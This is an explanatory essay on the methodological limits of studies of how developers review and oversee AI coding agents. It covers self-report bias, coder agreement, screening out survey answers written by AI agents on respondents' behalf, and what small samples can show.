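Developers know they are supposed to check an agent's work, and this may influence what they say about their own checking. The effect can be strong even when nobody lies, because a developer who usually reads diffs may remember the careful reviews and forget the times they accepted everything.

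Anonymity removes one reason to give a flattering answer. Wu and colleagues did not ask for names, and they stored the email addresses they needed for payments separately from the answers. To reduce memory errors, they asked about the past month or the most recent typical working month. Neither measure prevents flattering answers from respondents who want to think well of themselves.

A patient interviewer can get developers to admit to some less careful habits. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had not "messed around with the configurations too much, to be honest". Another called themselves "a lazy developer" while explaining that they wrote only the crucial part of a solution and left the rest to the agent. These admissions make the interviews more credible than uniformly careful accounts would be, though nobody can tell what the participants left out.

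### Themes that depend on the coder

Researchers who label interview passages have to decide where one theme ends and another begins. Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether settings made in advance and joint planning were two forms of oversight or one. After returning to the data, they kept the two separate because configuring an agent differs from actively steering it. Another team could reasonably have merged them and reported three forms of oversight instead of four, even though the developers' behavior was the same.

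One check is to have two people label the same material. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, one author labelled a session and another relabelled it without seeing the first set of labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two people agree on 90 of 100 passages and would have agreed on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Kumar and colleagues obtained 0.92 for developers' actions and 0.89 for the content of the chats.

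These are high scores, but they come from one session, and the second author labelled the same time segments as the first. Agreement shows only that two people can apply a set of labels consistently, and the labels may still miss what matters.

People labeling the same data also tend to agree less as the labels become more specific. In *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026), a case study of software development with agents, the people labeling incidents agreed on the broad class of all ten they compared, but on only six of seven at the next level and five of seven at the third. The developer under study also led the work of defining the labels. This developer knew the incidents best but had a stake in how the account turned out.

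AI tools now also influence how researchers label qualitative data. When Park and colleagues labelled their Reddit threads, they could already see a model's suggested labels. They corrected those they disagreed with, but people may accept a plausible suggestion that they would not have thought of themselves. While writing their article, Ververs and colleagues found that they and their agent had applied the labels for personal preferences too often, so they applied them more strictly. They arrived at their figure of 14 answers with pure preferences after that correction.

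### Survey answers written by machines

Survey respondents can now have an AI agent answer for them. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions to their survey and kept 203. They advertised it in public posts and offered $6 for a valid response, which may have attracted people who wanted only the money.

| Reason for exclusion | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Completed too quickly | 251 |
| Duplicate | 43 |
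| Incomplete | 38 |
| Failed an attention check | 27 |
| Identified itself as a bot or language model | 5 |
| Other rule-based reasons | 9 |
| Excluded after manual review | 7 |

The survey asked whether a human or an automated agent was completing it, but a dishonest respondent's agent could answer "human", so the researchers relied mainly on completion time to detect agents. Times for responses from the public posts and referrals fell into two groups, and the researchers excluded responses that took under 13 minutes. Some of these probably came from people clicking carelessly, and a few may have come from fast, honest readers. The cutoff would also have missed any agent told to wait before submitting.

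One response that passed the time limit had an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". The researchers caught it by reading the responses, but a slightly more careful respondent would have deleted those words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have kept some fraudulent responses and that the problem of detecting AI-written answers is still unsolved.

Undetected answers written by language models could make developers look more careful than they are, because a model asked how a professional reviews code will probably describe good practice. In the final sample, 105 of 202 respondents (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. If language models wrote 20 of those 105 answers, the share among the remaining 182 would be 47%.

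Wu and colleagues also checked whether their main results depended on how they recruited participants. The time limit removed about two-thirds of the remaining responses from the public channel and none from Prolific, but the main results pointed in the same direction in both groups. This agreement makes it less likely that the screening produced those results.

Huang and colleagues had less trouble with suspicious responses in 2025, when they sent each person a unique link and discarded only five of 104 responses. Participants find it harder to fake their part when researchers observe them over a video call, which is a growing advantage of small studies.

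### What zero out of 13 means

Huang and colleagues concluded that professional developers do not vibe code. Suppose they had chosen the 13 people they observed at random from all professional developers, and none of the 13 vibe coded. If a share *p* of all professional developers vibe code, each person chosen has a 1 − *p* chance of not doing so, and the chance that none of the 13 do is (1 − *p*)¹³.

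| True share who vibe code | Chance of finding none among 13 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 21% | 5% |
| 30% | 1% |

A researcher who wants an upper limit with 95% confidence looks for the share at which a result of zero would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)¹³ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

The true share could therefore be as high as about 21%, or one developer in five. A study would have to find no vibe coders among 59 randomly chosen developers to lower that limit to 5%, and none among 299 to lower it to 1%.

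The real uncertainty is greater because the sample was not random. The researchers found 12 of the 13 developers through their own networks, and people who know each other may work in similar ways. The researchers also saw each developer work on only one task on one day, so a developer who controls the agent at work could still vibe code at home.

The count of zero also depends on how vibe coding is defined. Three of the 13 developers did not necessarily review the agent's code. If vibe coding means only that nobody reads the code, as many as three might qualify, which would raise the upper limit to about 49%. Another developer wrote all the code himself during the session, so he had no agent-written code to accept without reading.

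None of the 99 survey respondents described agents as suitable for fully autonomous work. In a random sample, that result would give an upper limit of about 3% for the share of developers who hold that view. But the researchers inferred it from answers to broader questions, and a respondent who didn't mention full autonomy had not necessarily rejected it. One respondent wrote that a prototype of around 2,000 lines "can even be vibe coded efficiently". The study supports the claim that professionals often keep control, but not that they never vibe code.

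### What these studies do well

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a practice exists. It can also refute a universal claim, such as "experienced developers read every change."

Small studies can also explain how a practice works and why people adopt it. Two developers observed by Huang and colleagues both reviewed every change but corrected faults differently. One had the agent make the corrections, to "keep everything in the chat context". The other made them by hand, to avoid explaining everything again later. A log would show who made the corrections, but not that both developers were trying to manage the information the agent had.

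Telemetry can show that an agent ran for 20 minutes without interruption, but Park and colleagues had to ask developers what they did in the meantime.

Qualitative researchers often decide they have enough material when new cases stop producing new themes, a point called saturation. Park and colleagues stopped after 19 participants because later sessions had revealed no new stages or loops. Ververs and colleagues tested their labels on 18 further passages and did not need to change them. Saturation is a good reason to think that a list covers the common practices, but it doesn't show how common each one is. Even a random sample of 19 people would have a 14% chance of including nobody with a habit shared by one developer in ten, and a 68% chance if the habit were shared by one in 50.

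Saturation also applies only to the kind of people in the study. An interview with a developer at a hospital might add something new even if more interviews with experienced users at large technology companies may not.

For this reason, qualitative researchers often aim for transferability, meaning that they describe a finding in enough detail for readers to judge whether it fits another setting. For example, one developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about approving every line because coworkers relied on the developer to know the code in detail. If coworkers at another company rely on developers in the same way, the explanation may well apply there, regardless of how many of the 17 participants gave it.

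### Remedies that researchers have tried

Ververs and colleagues asked who should do each task before asking about accountability, to reduce the pressure on respondents to sound responsible. Respondents may still have had accountability in mind when answering the earlier questions.

Kumar and colleagues used a member check, in which researchers send their findings to participants and invite corrections. For example, a participant can point out that they were only waiting when the researcher thought they were paying close attention. Member checks are less useful for correcting findings that flatter participants, because few people will object to a report that makes them look careful.

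Other researchers combine several kinds of evidence about the same people. *Evolving with AI* (2026) combines long-term developer logs with 62 survey responses and five interviews, in which the researchers asked people to explain their answers. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) paired telemetry with survey answers from developers over five days of their normal work, long enough for some of the study's novelty to wear off. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* compares a developer's diary-like field notes with evidence from the repository. The notes can record why the developer made a decision, and the repository shows what changed.

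Combining sources is most useful when they disagree. In the study by Qiao and colleagues, test results matched understanding for eight of the ten developers. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests without understanding the solution, and the other passed few but explained it well. From test results alone, the researchers would have misjudged how well these two understood their work.

None of these methods corrects for who agrees to take part. Developers have to consent to recordings, diaries and detailed logs, and those who routinely accept code without reading it may be the least willing to be observed.
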